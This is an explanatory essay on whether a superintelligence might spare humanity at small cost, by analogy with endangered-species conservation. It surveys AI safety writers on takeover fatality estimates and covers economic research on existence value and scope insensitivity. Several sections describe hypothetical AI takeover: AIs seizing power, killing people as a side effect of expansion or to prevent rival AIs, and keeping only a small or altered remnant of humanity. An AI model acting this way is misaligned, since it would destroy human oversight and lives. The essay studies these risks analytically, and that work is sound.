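# Species conservation as an analogy for a superintelligence preserving humanity at small cost

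## The argument from endangered species to human survival

Humans have overwhelming power over nearly every other species. They could quickly wipe out the mountain gorilla or the giant panda if they set out to, and most people will never have any use for either animal. Yet governments, charities and private donors pay for reserves, patrols and breeding programmes that keep such species going. Some writers on artificial intelligence take this as grounds for hope about humanity's future. They reason that if people spare weaker species at small cost and for little return, an AI with as much power over humans as humans have over gorillas might spare humanity too.

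The AI in this argument is a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than all of humanity at nearly every task, including science, industry and strategy. Nobody has built one. The comparison matters most for what might follow an *AI takeover*, in which AIs that no human group controls gain effectively all power over the future. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, excludes from this definition an AI that acquired its power by paying or trading with humans and then largely kept its side of the deals. Such an AI would have promises to honour, whereas the argument from endangered species concerns an AI that has made none and that nobody could hold to any. Humans are in roughly the same position towards gorillas.

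The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which maintains the Red List of species at risk, calls a species *threatened* if it is vulnerable, endangered or critically endangered, in order of rising extinction risk. A species is *extinct in the wild* when it survives only in captivity, in cultivation, or in populations well outside its old range. *In situ* conservation protects a species in its own habitat, such as by policing a forest against poachers. *Ex situ* conservation keeps it somewhere else, in a zoo, a botanic garden, a seed bank or a freezer. A species can therefore count as saved even if none of its members lives anything like its ancestors did, and a superintelligence could save humanity in that sense too.

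### The six premises

Spelled out, the inference runs as follows.

1. Humans spend a small share of their resources on species that they have power over and little use for.
2. A superintelligence would have at least slight concern for humans.
3. Keeping humans alive would cost it a very small share of its resources.
4. An agent with slight concern pays so small a cost.
5. What it preserved would be human life in a form that humans want.
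6. The protection would be complete and lasting.

*Slight concern* here means a preference for human survival that carries very little weight next to the AI's other aims. If a superintelligence has slight concern, if keeping humans alive takes few resources, and if slight concern is enough to make an agent commit those resources, then humans stay alive. This conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4 alone. Human efforts to conserve gorillas and pandas serve as evidence that a powerful species can care a little about powerless ones without being designed to, and that slight concern can lead it to spend money on them.

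Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher (alignment is the work of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend), has defended the hopeful reading of the analogy. He thinks it safe to say that humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting what weaker creatures want. A contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, quoted this estimate and answered that people devote far more than that to meat, cheese and eggs. The reply does not refute premise 1, which is about animals for which people have little use, but it does show that the argument selects one of several ways people treat animals.

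Elon Musk has drawn different lessons from how humans treat other primates. In an interview with Axios, *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he warned that *Homo sapiens*, once it became much smarter than the other primates, pushed them into small habitats, cages and zoos, and that humans might go the same way. By April 2023 he was using the comparison as reassurance. UnHerd (2023) reported his argument that humans could wipe out chimpanzees but choose not to, and that an AI built to value understanding the universe would likewise pose less of a threat. Man of Many quotes him as saying that people are "actually glad that they exist". In *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), the advocacy group Rise for Animals instead considered farms and ants in kitchens, and feared that AI might one day farm people. The comparison alone gives no reason to expect that AI would treat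 humans as humans treat gorillas rather than ants, so premise 2 has to supply that reason independently.

Premise 2 also assumes that any tiny preference an AI has about humans is in their favour. Christiano writes that tiny preferences "one way or the other" would outweigh whatever an AI gained by grabbing slightly more resources, so a tiny preference against having humans around would be just as decisive as one for it.

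The last two premises concern whether humanity would survive in a way anyone would welcome, rather than merely survive. John Clark Levin, in a 2026 post in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, groups outright extinction with a future in which a tiny, wholly powerless remnant of humanity lives in zoo-like conditions. Someone who agrees could accept the first four premises and take no comfort from them. Those premises would also offer no comfort if a superintelligence protected people well for a century and then used the planet for something else.

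### Why the size of the universe does not help

A weaker argument, often made alongside this one, holds that the universe is so large that even an AI with no interest in humans would leave Earth alone. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, asks why a machine in conflict with humanity would stay on Earth, which holds a tiny amount of matter and energy compared with the rest of the Solar System's planets, moons and asteroids.

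Eliezer Yudkowsky had already answered arguments of this type. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended, and MIRI hosts his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures its light. To keep Earth alive it would have to leave a gap. The size of the gap is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun. With a planetary radius *r* of 6.4 million metres and a distance *d* of 150 billion metres,

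π*r*² / 4π*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky then takes the same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which he puts at $170 billion. It comes to $77.18. Arnault would never notice the loss of $77, and he still does not send $77 to whoever would like to have it.

Let *c* be the share of an AI's resources that it gives up by sparing humanity, and *v* the largest share it would be willing to give up to do so. The AI spares humanity if *v* is greater than *c*. A larger universe makes *c* smaller, but *c* never reaches zero, because an AI that leaves a gap in its shell always has slightly less energy for everything else it wants. For an indifferent AI, *v* is exactly zero, so it won't spare humanity however large the universe is.

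Yudkowsky's essay also considers whether a rich enough agent might do the favour by accident, by scattering small sums about. Arnault would go bankrupt before he had bought three billion things at $77 each, and far more than three billion things cost $77. Yudkowsky does not claim that Arnault has never done any good, and he agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to". His point is that whether Arnault spends the money depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his having $170 billion.

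Yudkowsky himself identifies a disputable assumption in the example, that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight. A more easygoing one might take only a few gigawatts. His short answer is that a company whose AI wandered off into the woods with a solar panel would call it a failure and build a more driven one. Greenblatt, who is on the other side of the debate, reaches a similar conclusion. If several AIs hold power and only some want rapid industrial growth, he expects the growth to happen anyway unless the rest coordinate or fight to prevent it.

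In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, uses animals to reach the same conclusion about indifference. He argues that the biosphere contains usable energy and that an AI could harvest both it and the Sun. Even if the AI harvested only the Sun, Earth would freeze. The AI would also have a reason to get rid of people, since a species that has just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a rival.

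Soares then takes up the objection that humans have not killed all the cows. He replies that the horse population fell dramatically after the automobile was invented. Cows remain numerous partly because nobody yet knows how to turn the matter in a cow into something more useful, and cultured meat may change that. The objector responds that there are still plenty of horses because people like them. Soares agrees that the horses that outlasted their economic usefulness are alive because some humans care about them and enjoy having them around. He grants that an AI would not kill humans if it felt that way about them, and felt it more strongly than about anything it could make from the same matter.

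With this concession, Soares agrees with his opponents that concern can keep a useless species alive, but he doubts that anyone can produce that concern in an AI. He thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. Arguments that a superintelligence would keep humans alive to trade with them, or because it expected some other powerful being to repay the kindness, are separate because they do not depend on its caring about humans.

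### Who accepts the argument

None of the four writers thinks humanity would survive rule by a truly indifferent superintelligence. Greenblatt says that AIs with effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano objected that Soares had argued only this easy part. Christiano guesses that keeping humans alive would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. He therefore considers whether the AI has any preference at all about humans "the crux of the issue", and he thought Soares had not engaged with it. Soares replied that he had never meant to, because the post was for people who still believed an indifferent AI would leave them alone.

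Christiano and Greenblatt both find it plausible that an AI would care slightly about humans, and that this would be enough to stop it from killing them merely for resources. Neither expects a takeover to be safe. Christiano, though on the optimistic side of the dispute, put the chance of billions of deaths at "more like a 50% than a 99%". His main reasons lie outside the conservation argument, and a slight wish to keep humans alive would do little against them. AIs at war with one another may seize whatever gives them an edge, and an AI too weak to be sure of winning may kill people to win. An AI may also want something specific that is incompatible with human life, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre.

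Greenblatt's guesses, which he calls speculative, are close to Christiano's. He estimates that a takeover would kill about half of the people then living, in expectation, and would have around a 25% chance of causing extinction. Levin thinks this gives too much probability to outcomes in which billions die but the rest survive. Such an outcome would require an AI that values human life enough to disempower people without killing them, but too little to avoid killing billions afterwards as a side effect. He adds that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, which would give the AI a reason to kill the survivors too. He estimates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from how each man expects the fighting to go, and a reader could accept either estimate without changing their mind about whether an AI is likely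 to have slight concern for humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument. MIRI, the institute they lead, holds in *The Problem* (2024) that smarter-than-human AI built this decade would bring an unprecedented catastrophe. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. The two men discuss the conservation comparison in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main objection is to premise 2. They expect an AI to end up with strange desires of its own, and they regard the human wish to preserve nature as a quirk it would be unlikely to share. They also object to premise 5, arguing that even an AI that did share the wish might alter people, since people preserve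 the parts of nature that appeal to them and would gladly alter some of the rest.

Soares seems to take that second objection seriously. In his exchange with Christiano under the earlier post, he called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He expected such an AI to keep an optimised facsimile, adjusted to its own tastes, and he did not count that as humanity's survival.

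## Existence value and willingness to pay for endangered species

Premise 1 concerns species that people have little use for, but much conservation money goes to useful ones. People eat salmon, and whales attract paying tourists, so a coastal town that pays to protect its whales may care only about the income from whale-watching. Such spending is poor evidence that powerful beings look after useless ones. Since the 1960s, economists have tried to find out what people would give up to preserve a species that does nothing for them.

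### Krutilla and the value of mere existence

*The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf 2016) traces the history of a long division between two camps of American conservationists. Gifford Pinchot, an early head of what became the US Forest Service, wanted land and timber managed for the greatest good of the greatest number. John Muir, who founded the Sierra Club, wanted wild places left as they were. He said that rattlesnakes are "good for themselves". Economists sided with Pinchot, and the ecologist Aldo Leopold despaired of them. He doubted that more than 5 per cent of the 22,000 higher plants and animals native to Wisconsin could be put to any economic use. He also complained that people who loved a threatened songbird had to invent an economic excuse for saving it.

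In 1958 John Krutilla, an economist at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, co-wrote a book on river dams that treated the beauty of wilderness as a matter outside economics. His 1967 paper "Conservation Reconsidered" reversed this. He argued that if some people mind losing a canyon to a dam, that loss is one of the dam's costs. Some people, he wrote, valued the "mere existence" of biological and geological variety and felt impoverished by the loss of a species. He also expected preservation to become more valuable relative to development, because industry keeps finding substitutes for scarce raw materials but cannot manufacture a substitute for an unspoiled landscape.

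Economists now sort the reasons for paying by what the payer hopes to get. *Use value* comes from watching, hunting or eating the animal. *Option value* is what someone would pay to keep the chance of using it later. Krutilla drew this idea from a 1964 paper by Burton Weisbrod, and added that a decision to flood a valley cannot be reversed, unlike a decision to spare it. *Bequest value* comes from the use one's descendants will make of the thing. *Existence value* is the worth people place on a thing's continued existence, apart from any use they will make of it.

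Suppose a species of snail lives in a flooded cave that no diver can ever enter. Biologists know of it only from traces of its DNA in a spring, and it has no medical or scientific promise. It has no use value because nobody will see it, no option value because nobody will be able to see it later, and no bequest value because a donor's grandchildren won't be able to see it either. If someone would still give a dollar to stop a factory from poisoning the spring, that dollar measures only the existence value they place on the snail.

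In practice, existence value is hard to separate from other values. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, prefers the term "passive use value" and applies it even to places that neither the payer nor perhaps anyone else will visit. But *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach* notes that many definitions of passive use value include bequest value, so an estimate of it may include some of what parents would pay for their children to watch whales. Aldred (1994), in *Existence Value, Welfare and Altruism*, distinguishes existence value from several other things. People can still enjoy wildlife books and films after a species is extinct, so that pleasure cannot be existence value. Pleasure in other people's enjoyment of an animal depends on their using it. Beauty cannot be the whole explanation, because people also value ugly species such as slugs.

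Aldred then asks what the payer gets in return. Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson argued in a 1989 book that people who pay on principle get satisfaction from living up to it, which makes the payment self-interested. Aldred thinks this confuses wanting something with being better off for having it. He borrows the economist Amartya Sen's idea of *commitment*, in which a person knowingly picks an option that leaves them worse off than another available one. On this account, somebody can want the snail to survive, pay a dollar for it, and be worse off as a result. Premise 1 holds on either view, since it requires only that people pay.

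### How a contingent valuation survey works

Existence value hardly shows up in market data. A researcher can estimate what a fishing spot is worth from what anglers spend to get there, but people can value a snail's existence without ever travelling to see it. A referendum could reveal the value, but governments rarely hold one on a single species. Economists therefore use *contingent valuation*, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a described public good. A public good is one that nobody can keep for themselves, such as clean air or the survival of the whooping crane.

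In the kind of survey Carson recommends, researchers first describe the problem and a plan that the government is considering, in language that someone who left school early can follow. They test the wording beforehand on focus groups and in pilot studies. Next they explain how people would pay, usually through a tax or utility bill that nobody could avoid once the plan went ahead. In the simplest version, they then ask people to vote for or against the plan at a given cost to their household, such as $50, and vary that cost randomly across households. Follow-up questions help identify people who did not believe the scenario.

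The answers yield an estimate of *willingness to pay*, the most money a person would give up to obtain a stated outcome. Suppose that 60 per cent of households say yes at $10, 40 per cent at $50 and 20 per cent at $100. A cautious analyst assumes that nobody would pay a cent more than the highest price their group accepted. Then 20 per cent of households are willing to pay $100, another 20 per cent $50, another 20 per cent $10, and the remaining 40 per cent nothing, which gives an average of

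0.2 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 + 0.2 × $10 = $32.

Multiplying the average by the number of households in the region or country gives the total.

The best-known survey of this type followed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989. Carson and his colleagues, working for the state of Alaska, estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Carson reports that another team valued the lost recreation in the area at $4 million. If both figures are roughly right, people who were never going to visit the coast bore almost all of the loss.

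Few surveys are done that carefully. The Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Oregon study shows how increasing abundance of ESA listed salmon can translate* describes one on Oregon's coho salmon, in which households chose between recovery plans costing $10 to $350 a year and taking no action at no cost. Only 21 per cent of the questionnaires came back. The researchers multiplied the average willingness to pay by the number of households in the Pacific Northwest, which is valid only if people who didn't reply care about salmon as much as those who did.

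### What people say they would pay

In 1996, John Loomis and Douglas White pooled 38 usable estimates of willingness to pay from the 20 American survey studies on rare species then available. *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species* (Richardson and Loomis, 2009) expanded the collection to 67 estimates from 31 studies. The averages below come from the 2009 paper and are in 2006 dollars.

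| Species | Average stated payment | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Striped shiner (a minnow) | $8 | yearly |
| Sea turtle | $19 | yearly |
| Gray whale | $35 | yearly |
| Bald eagle | $39 | yearly |
| Sea lion | $71 | yearly |
| Wolf | $61 | once |
| Monk seal | $166 | once |
| Humpback whale | $240 | once |

People offered more when the plan would produce a larger change in the animal's population, and visitors to an area offered more than ordinary households. Other things being equal, people offered 115 to 180 per cent more for large, appealing animals than for others, and surveys from 1995 onwards produced higher figures than earlier ones. Survey methods and response rates also explain some of the variation. One study asked people to rate packages of options instead of pricing a single plan, and its estimate was about $200 higher than the rest. In the model that Richardson and Loomis prefer,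 doubling the response rate cuts the estimate by about a third, as one would expect if people who care about the animal are more likely to reply.

The useful comparison for premise 1 is between species that people use and species that they don't. Stated payments were about $39 lower for species with no use value, other things being equal. That is a large drop relative to the yearly sums in the table, though only about ten of the 67 estimates were for such species. Households in Orange County, California, said they would still pay about $28 a year for the Riverside fairy shrimp, a small crustacean that hardly anyone goes to look at.

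In *The worth of wildlife*, Subroy, Gunawardena and colleagues (2019) extended the analysis beyond the United States, using 109 estimates from 47 studies in 19 countries. Average willingness to pay was $414 per household in 2016 dollars. People were again willing to pay more for threatened and charismatic species, but neither the country's wealth nor the use of colour photographs in the survey made a significant difference. David Pannell, a co-author, explains in a 2019 blog post, also titled *The worth of wildlife*, that the $414 is a single payment, not a yearly one. He adds that the team excluded many studies because their surveys asked about "protecting" a species without specifying from what, or how well.

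These household sums look modest until someone multiplies them. Richardson and Loomis use their statistical model to value a 50 per cent increase in sea otters, and get about $88 per household. A region with a million households would then value the extra otters at $88 million. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so the national total would be

130 million × $88 ≈ $11.4 billion.

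Richardson and Loomis warn that people who live far from an animal may value it less, so the national figure could be much too high. The totals for different species also can't be added together, because each survey presents one animal on its own, and people offer less for an item when it comes later in a list.

### Saying and paying

Survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay *hypothetical bias*, and they have often measured it by asking one group a hypothetical question and another group for real money. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) covers 462 such comparisons from 87 studies, about half of them on ordinary private goods. On average, the stated amount was 2.11 times the real one. A few very large overstatements raise that average, and the median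 was 1.41.

One experiment, *An examination of the disparity between hypothetical and actual willingness to pay* (2007), compared what people in a survey said they would give to conserve the threatened red kite in Wales with what people actually gave to the Welsh Kite Trust. The stated average was three times the actual one, but among people who named a sum, stated and actual payments matched. The excess came from people who said they would give something but would have given nothing. Surveys like this one therefore exaggerate how many people care enough to pay, more than they exaggerate how much the payers would give.

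Researchers can shrink the gap by warning people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, asking them afterwards how certain they are, or persuading them that their answers will influence a real decision. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, reviewed 131 studies and found that all three methods help. In the comparisons that Atozou and colleagues collected, the median ratio falls to 1.08 where researchers used a correction of this kind.

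Carson goes further and denies that we can learn much about good surveys from the cash experiments. In many of them, experimenters repeatedly tell respondents that nothing depends on their answers, which is the opposite of what a careful survey does. He thinks donations are a poor measure too. A person who wants kites in Wales has reason to promise money, so that somebody starts an appeal, and then to let others pay. Their actual donation then understates what the kites are worth to them. He prefers to compare surveys with behaviour, such as travel to fishing sites or the prices of houses near parks. Across 616 such comparisons, the survey figures were slightly lower, averaging 0.89 of the figures from behaviour.

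That result supports the method in general more than its use for existence value, because travel and house prices reveal only what people will pay for things they use. Carson's comparisons of surveys with real ballots are closer to a test of existence value. In the few American cases where researchers asked people nearly the same question that voters later faced on a ballot, the results agreed well, and the surveys underestimated support when researchers counted "don't know" as "no". Ballot measures bind people to pay, but they usually mix use value with existence value.

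Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, published in the same issue as Carson's article, concludes that the method is "hopeless". Besides hypothetical bias, he objects that people offer about the same amount for a little of a good as for a lot, and that there is a large gap between what they would pay for something and what they would demand to give it up. His most fundamental objection is that respondents have no settled preference to report and are "inventing their answers on the fly". If he is right, dividing the answers by two won't make them valid. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, answer his criticisms but do not claim to have settled the matter. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Exxon paid for much of the early research against the method and Carson has spent decades running such surveys for governments.

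Premise 1 can hold even if the survey figures are much too high. Dividing the $88 for sea otters by 2.11, and then assuming that every household that ignored the questionnaire places no value on otters, leaves about $20. The second step removes about half because typical response rates in these surveys were near 50 per cent. The threshold in Paul Christiano's claim was a millionth of humanity's resources, and a millionth of an $80,000 income is 8 cents. The same adjustments reduce even the $8 for the striped shiner only to about $2. Hausman would reject the arithmetic along with the surveys, but he would still have to account for the people who donated to the Welsh Kite Trust. Some of them may have given because they like watching kites, so their donations may not reflect pure existence value either.

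Christiano's claim, however, was about what weaker creatures *want*, whereas these surveys measure what people would pay for changes in a population, such as more salmon returning from the sea, growth in otter numbers, or a species' survival. Krutilla's phrase about variety also covered rock formations, which have no wishes to respect. Some of the people who pay do care what happens to individual animals. Carson argues that knowing that oil has coated seabirds can be a loss to people even if the bird population recovers completely. But a single dollar figure cannot separate that sympathy from a wish to preserve the species, and people can have one without the other. Carson suggests that people might welcome a few more wolves but object to a lot more, a limit that does not benefit the wolves. A household that offers $8 for the striped shiner wants the species to exist, but may never have considered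 the welfare of individual fish.

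## Scope insensitivity: paying the same for few or many

That household may not have considered how many fish it was paying for, either. Hausman was objecting to what economists call *scope insensitivity*, valuing a large amount of a good about as much as a small amount. It also raises a problem for the argument about AI, because someone who would pay no more for a hundred thousand gorillas than for a thousand will choose the thousand if they cost less.

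### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to test whether surveys can measure the value of things people don't use. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes what became the best-known experiment on scope. Desvousges later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

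The questionnaire described ponds of waste oil in the south-western United States, where migrating waterfowl land and die. A proposed federal rule would make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets, and households would bear the cost through higher prices. Respondents stated the most their household would agree to pay each year. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in the number of birds saved each year (about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000) and in how they described the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route ("much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent").

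Recruiters approached shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls in May and June 1991. Atlanta lies well away from the route, so few shoppers would ever watch or hunt these birds. Each shopper received one version at random, and 1,205 completed it. The team then discarded answers that named no sum, rejected the whole exercise or looked implausible, such as offers above a quarter of household income, which left about 70 per cent of the answers.

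| Birds saved each year | Usable answers | Mean offer | Median offer | Mean offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Tests comparing the full distributions of answers found no significant difference between any two versions. When the team adjusted for respondents' characteristics, the better-fitting statistical model gave means of $59, $59 and $71, which also did not differ significantly. A worse-fitting model gave $123 for the largest number of birds and about $80 for the other two, a gap that was significant only by a lenient test. Individual offers varied so widely that the samples would have needed to be at least twice as large for the $12 gap to be significant. The experiment therefore can't rule out some effect of numbers, but a hundredfold increase in birds clearly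 did not raise offers anywhere near a hundredfold.

No version put a species at risk, because even the largest toll was a small fraction of the birds on the route. A respondent who cared only about species surviving had little reason to pay. Those who did pay presumably cared about the birds that were dying, which makes it odder that the number of deaths mattered so little to them.

The same team ran another experiment, asking some of 1,607 shoppers about a programme to limit the damage from small oil spills and others about one that covered all spills. People offered no more for the larger programme, whether they named their own sum or voted on a stated price. But the question format strongly affected the amounts people accepted. When asked to vote yes or no on paying $1,000 a year, 34 per cent said yes, while only 3 per cent of those who named their own sum offered that much.

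### A part worth as much as the whole

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch found a related pattern, which they called *embedding*, in a telephone survey of greater Vancouver residents (*Valuing public goods*, 1992). One group valued a long list of environmental services, including wildlife protection, waste disposal and disaster preparedness. They then said how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of the disaster preparedness share should go to rescue equipment and personnel. A second group started with disaster preparedness, and a third valued only the rescue equipment and personnel. *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation* (Bishop, 2018) reproduces the mean answers.

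| Good | Started with the full list | Started with disaster preparedness | Asked only about rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

Each group valued the first item it was asked about at well over $100, and the medians of those first answers did not differ significantly. Respondents valued rescue services at $123 alone and $14 as part of the full list. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that the value of a public good is arbitrary, since it depends on how large a package the researcher puts it in.

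Ordinary economics predicts some of this. A person who has just paid for clean air and wildlife has less money left for rescue equipment, and may also need it less. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, argues that we should expect large effects of this kind. Bishop, however, concedes that a fall from $152 to $29 may be hard to believe.

### Four explanations

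Kahneman came to think that the answers expressed attitudes rather than prices. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) argues that a respondent pictures one typical case, perhaps an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and turns the strength of their feeling about it into dollars. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. People make similar errors when no money is involved. For example, they judge a past medical procedure by a typical painful moment and give little weight to how long it lasted.

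Kahneman also had evidence that the amounts people say they would pay reflect their general feeling about a problem. He and Ilana Ritov gave 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum short descriptions of public problems, 37 in all, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Some visitors said how much they would pay, while others rated the problem's importance, their political support for a remedy or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The problems ranked in much the same order on all four measures.

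On this account, numbers can affect how much people will pay when respondents can tell whether a figure is large or small, which is easier with several figures side by side. But people then seem to add a little for size when they should multiply by it. Kahneman and Ritov told respondents how far various species had declined in a coastal preserve and let them direct part of a $40 contribution to each one. A steeper decline raised the contribution by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species.

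Kahneman and Knetsch had earlier proposed that people buy moral satisfaction. A donor may feel they have done their part just as well by saving 2,000 birds as by saving 200,000. Bishop objects that this mixes two ideas. One is "warm glow", the economist James Andreoni's term for the pleasure of giving something oneself. A donor who enjoys giving but also cares about birds will still pay more to save more of them, so Andreoni's warm glow makes people offer the same amount for any number of birds only if they care solely about giving. The other idea is that respondents enjoy feeling generous without paying, because the survey never collects the money. If that were the cause, embedding should vanish when people spend real money on themselves. Yet Bishop points to experiments in which Ian Bateman and colleagues found it with restaurant vouchers, and Clark and Friesen found it with bundles of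 orange juice, pens and cameras. In Clark and Friesen's experiment it disappeared when the goods went to charity, where good feelings ought to have been strongest. The eleven experiments in Baron and Greene's *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (1996) also generally counted against warm glow.

A larger amount of a good may also really be worth little more to people, or even less. Thomas Heberlein and colleagues found that people in northern Wisconsin would pay more to raise the number of wolves from about 200 to 300 than to raise it to 800, because many feared for their pets, their livestock and the deer herd. Nobody has offered a comparable reason for wanting fewer ducks saved from oil. Kahneman and colleagues also think that explanations based on diminishing value have implausible implications. If a few clean lakes nearly satisfied the public's demand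 for clean lakes, letting the rest of Ontario's lakes be polluted would be little loss to the public.

The last explanation is that the survey was poor. Respondents may doubt that a large programme would work, or misunderstand what it includes. In Carson's example, a survey describes buying a habitat to protect two of its five endangered species. Respondents may realise that the purchase would protect all five and value it accordingly. Other possible faults, according to Bishop, are small samples and interviews in shopping malls, where people may not concentrate. The bird study used mall shoppers, and its three descriptions all sounded small to anyone who went by the percentages instead of the counts. However, Desvousges and colleagues had spent about three months testing drafts of the bird questionnaire on 199 people.

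### Scope tests and the adding-up test

In a *scope test*, researchers ask separate random samples what they would pay for different amounts of a good, then check whether people offered more of it would pay more. In 1993 a panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow recommended such tests for surveys like those used after oil spills. The bird study was one of the few experiments the panel discussed.

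Carson accepts that a survey can produce insensitivity, but he says that good design, pretesting and interviewing can generally avoid it. He counted more than 30 tests on independent samples, where critics had said there were few. He also re-examined an often-cited early result of Kahneman's, that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect all of Ontario's lakes than to protect those of one small district. The result came from a short telephone survey that gave little description of the plan. Kahneman had published no statistical test, and his own graph showed a difference of about 50 per cent. In 2018 Bishop said that many studies had passed scope tests. Richardson and Loomis's pooled estimates for rare species also suggest sensitivity to scope, since they rose with the size of the population change.

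A survey can pass a scope test even if respondents give little or no weight to numbers. Carson and his colleagues found that people would pay more to repair damage from the pesticide DDT in Los Angeles Harbor when it affected four species than when it affected two. Kahneman and colleagues point out that the two-species version covered only obscure fish, while the four-species version added the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon. Respondents may have offered more for the eagle, regardless of the number of species. Even when numbers do affect offers, the effect can be very small. Kahneman and colleagues cite a survey on chlorinated drinking water in which a risk of death about 600 times larger raised the average offer only from $3.78 to $15.23.

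Critics therefore want to test the size of the increase. Suppose a river clean-up has two stages. One group offers $30 for the first stage, and another, told that the first stage is already going ahead, offers $20 for the second. A third group, asked about both stages together, should offer about $50. If it offers $35, a large enough survey will pass the scope test, because $35 is more than $30, but it will fail this *adding-up test*. Carson replies that economic theory implies only that more of a good thing should not be worth less. Working out how much more it should be worth requires extra assumptions that he thinks rarely hold for the goods in these surveys.

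Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, looked for published studies that make it possible to judge whether the response to scope is large enough. They found three and judged the response too small in all of them, including one that had passed the ordinary scope test. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), who had run that study, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the critics had misread it. The critics had already given the same questionnaire to new respondents, with the programme split into four stages. In Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, the amounts people would pay for each stage separately added up to about three times the amount for the whole programme.

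Several rounds of dispute have neither overturned this result nor convinced the other side. Whitehead, in *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates*, reanalysed the data by three other methods, and in two of them the whole did not differ significantly from the sum of its parts. He also complained about the quality of the data, because the share of people saying yes did not always fall as the price rose. The critics replied in 2020 that he had wrongly added medians as if they were means, and that 12 of the 15 datasets in his own papers had the same irregularity. Whitehead (2024) admits one mistake, says that correcting it leaves his conclusions unchanged, and defends the other choices as mostly standard practice. In a blog post, *Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025), an economist concludes that the critics won the exchange. Both sides now accept that surveys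 can pass a scope test, since many have, but they still disagree about whether the increases are large enough to count as sensible prices.

### From birds to a remnant of humanity

None of these researchers was writing about AI, so applying their findings to the fate of humanity is an inference. The inference is relevant to premise 4, that an agent with slight concern will make so small a sacrifice. Under that premise the choice is all or nothing, but a superintelligence could also preserve some people and not others.

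Two imaginary AIs are each willing to give up as much as 100 units of resources to save all eight billion people. Saving people takes one unit per 100 million, or 80 units for everyone. If the AIs must save everyone or no one, both save everyone, because 80 is less than 100. In a second case, they can choose how many people to keep.

The first AI's concern doesn't grow with numbers, so it values a thousand survivors at 100 units, the same as eight billion. Keeping a thousand people takes 0.00001 units and leaves it almost 100 units ahead, while keeping everyone would leave it only 20 ahead, so it keeps the thousand. The second AI's concern grows in proportion to numbers. It values every 100 million people at 1.25 units and needs 1 unit to keep them, so it keeps everyone. Knowing how much an AI would give up to save all of humanity therefore doesn't tell us whether it would do so.

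Human answers mostly fall between these extremes. Suppose that *n* survivors are worth

*V*(*n*) = 100 × (*n* / 8 billion)^*a*

units, where *a* is the *scope elasticity*, roughly the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when the quantity rises by 1 per cent. The AI adds people until one more would cost as much as it adds in value. At the costs above, it stops at these numbers:

| How concern grows with numbers | *a* | People kept |
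|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | The smallest group that satisfies it |
| As the mean offers for birds did | 0.02 | About 190 million |
| As the offers for safer water did | 0.22 | About 1.5 billion |
| In proportion | 1 | All 8 billion |

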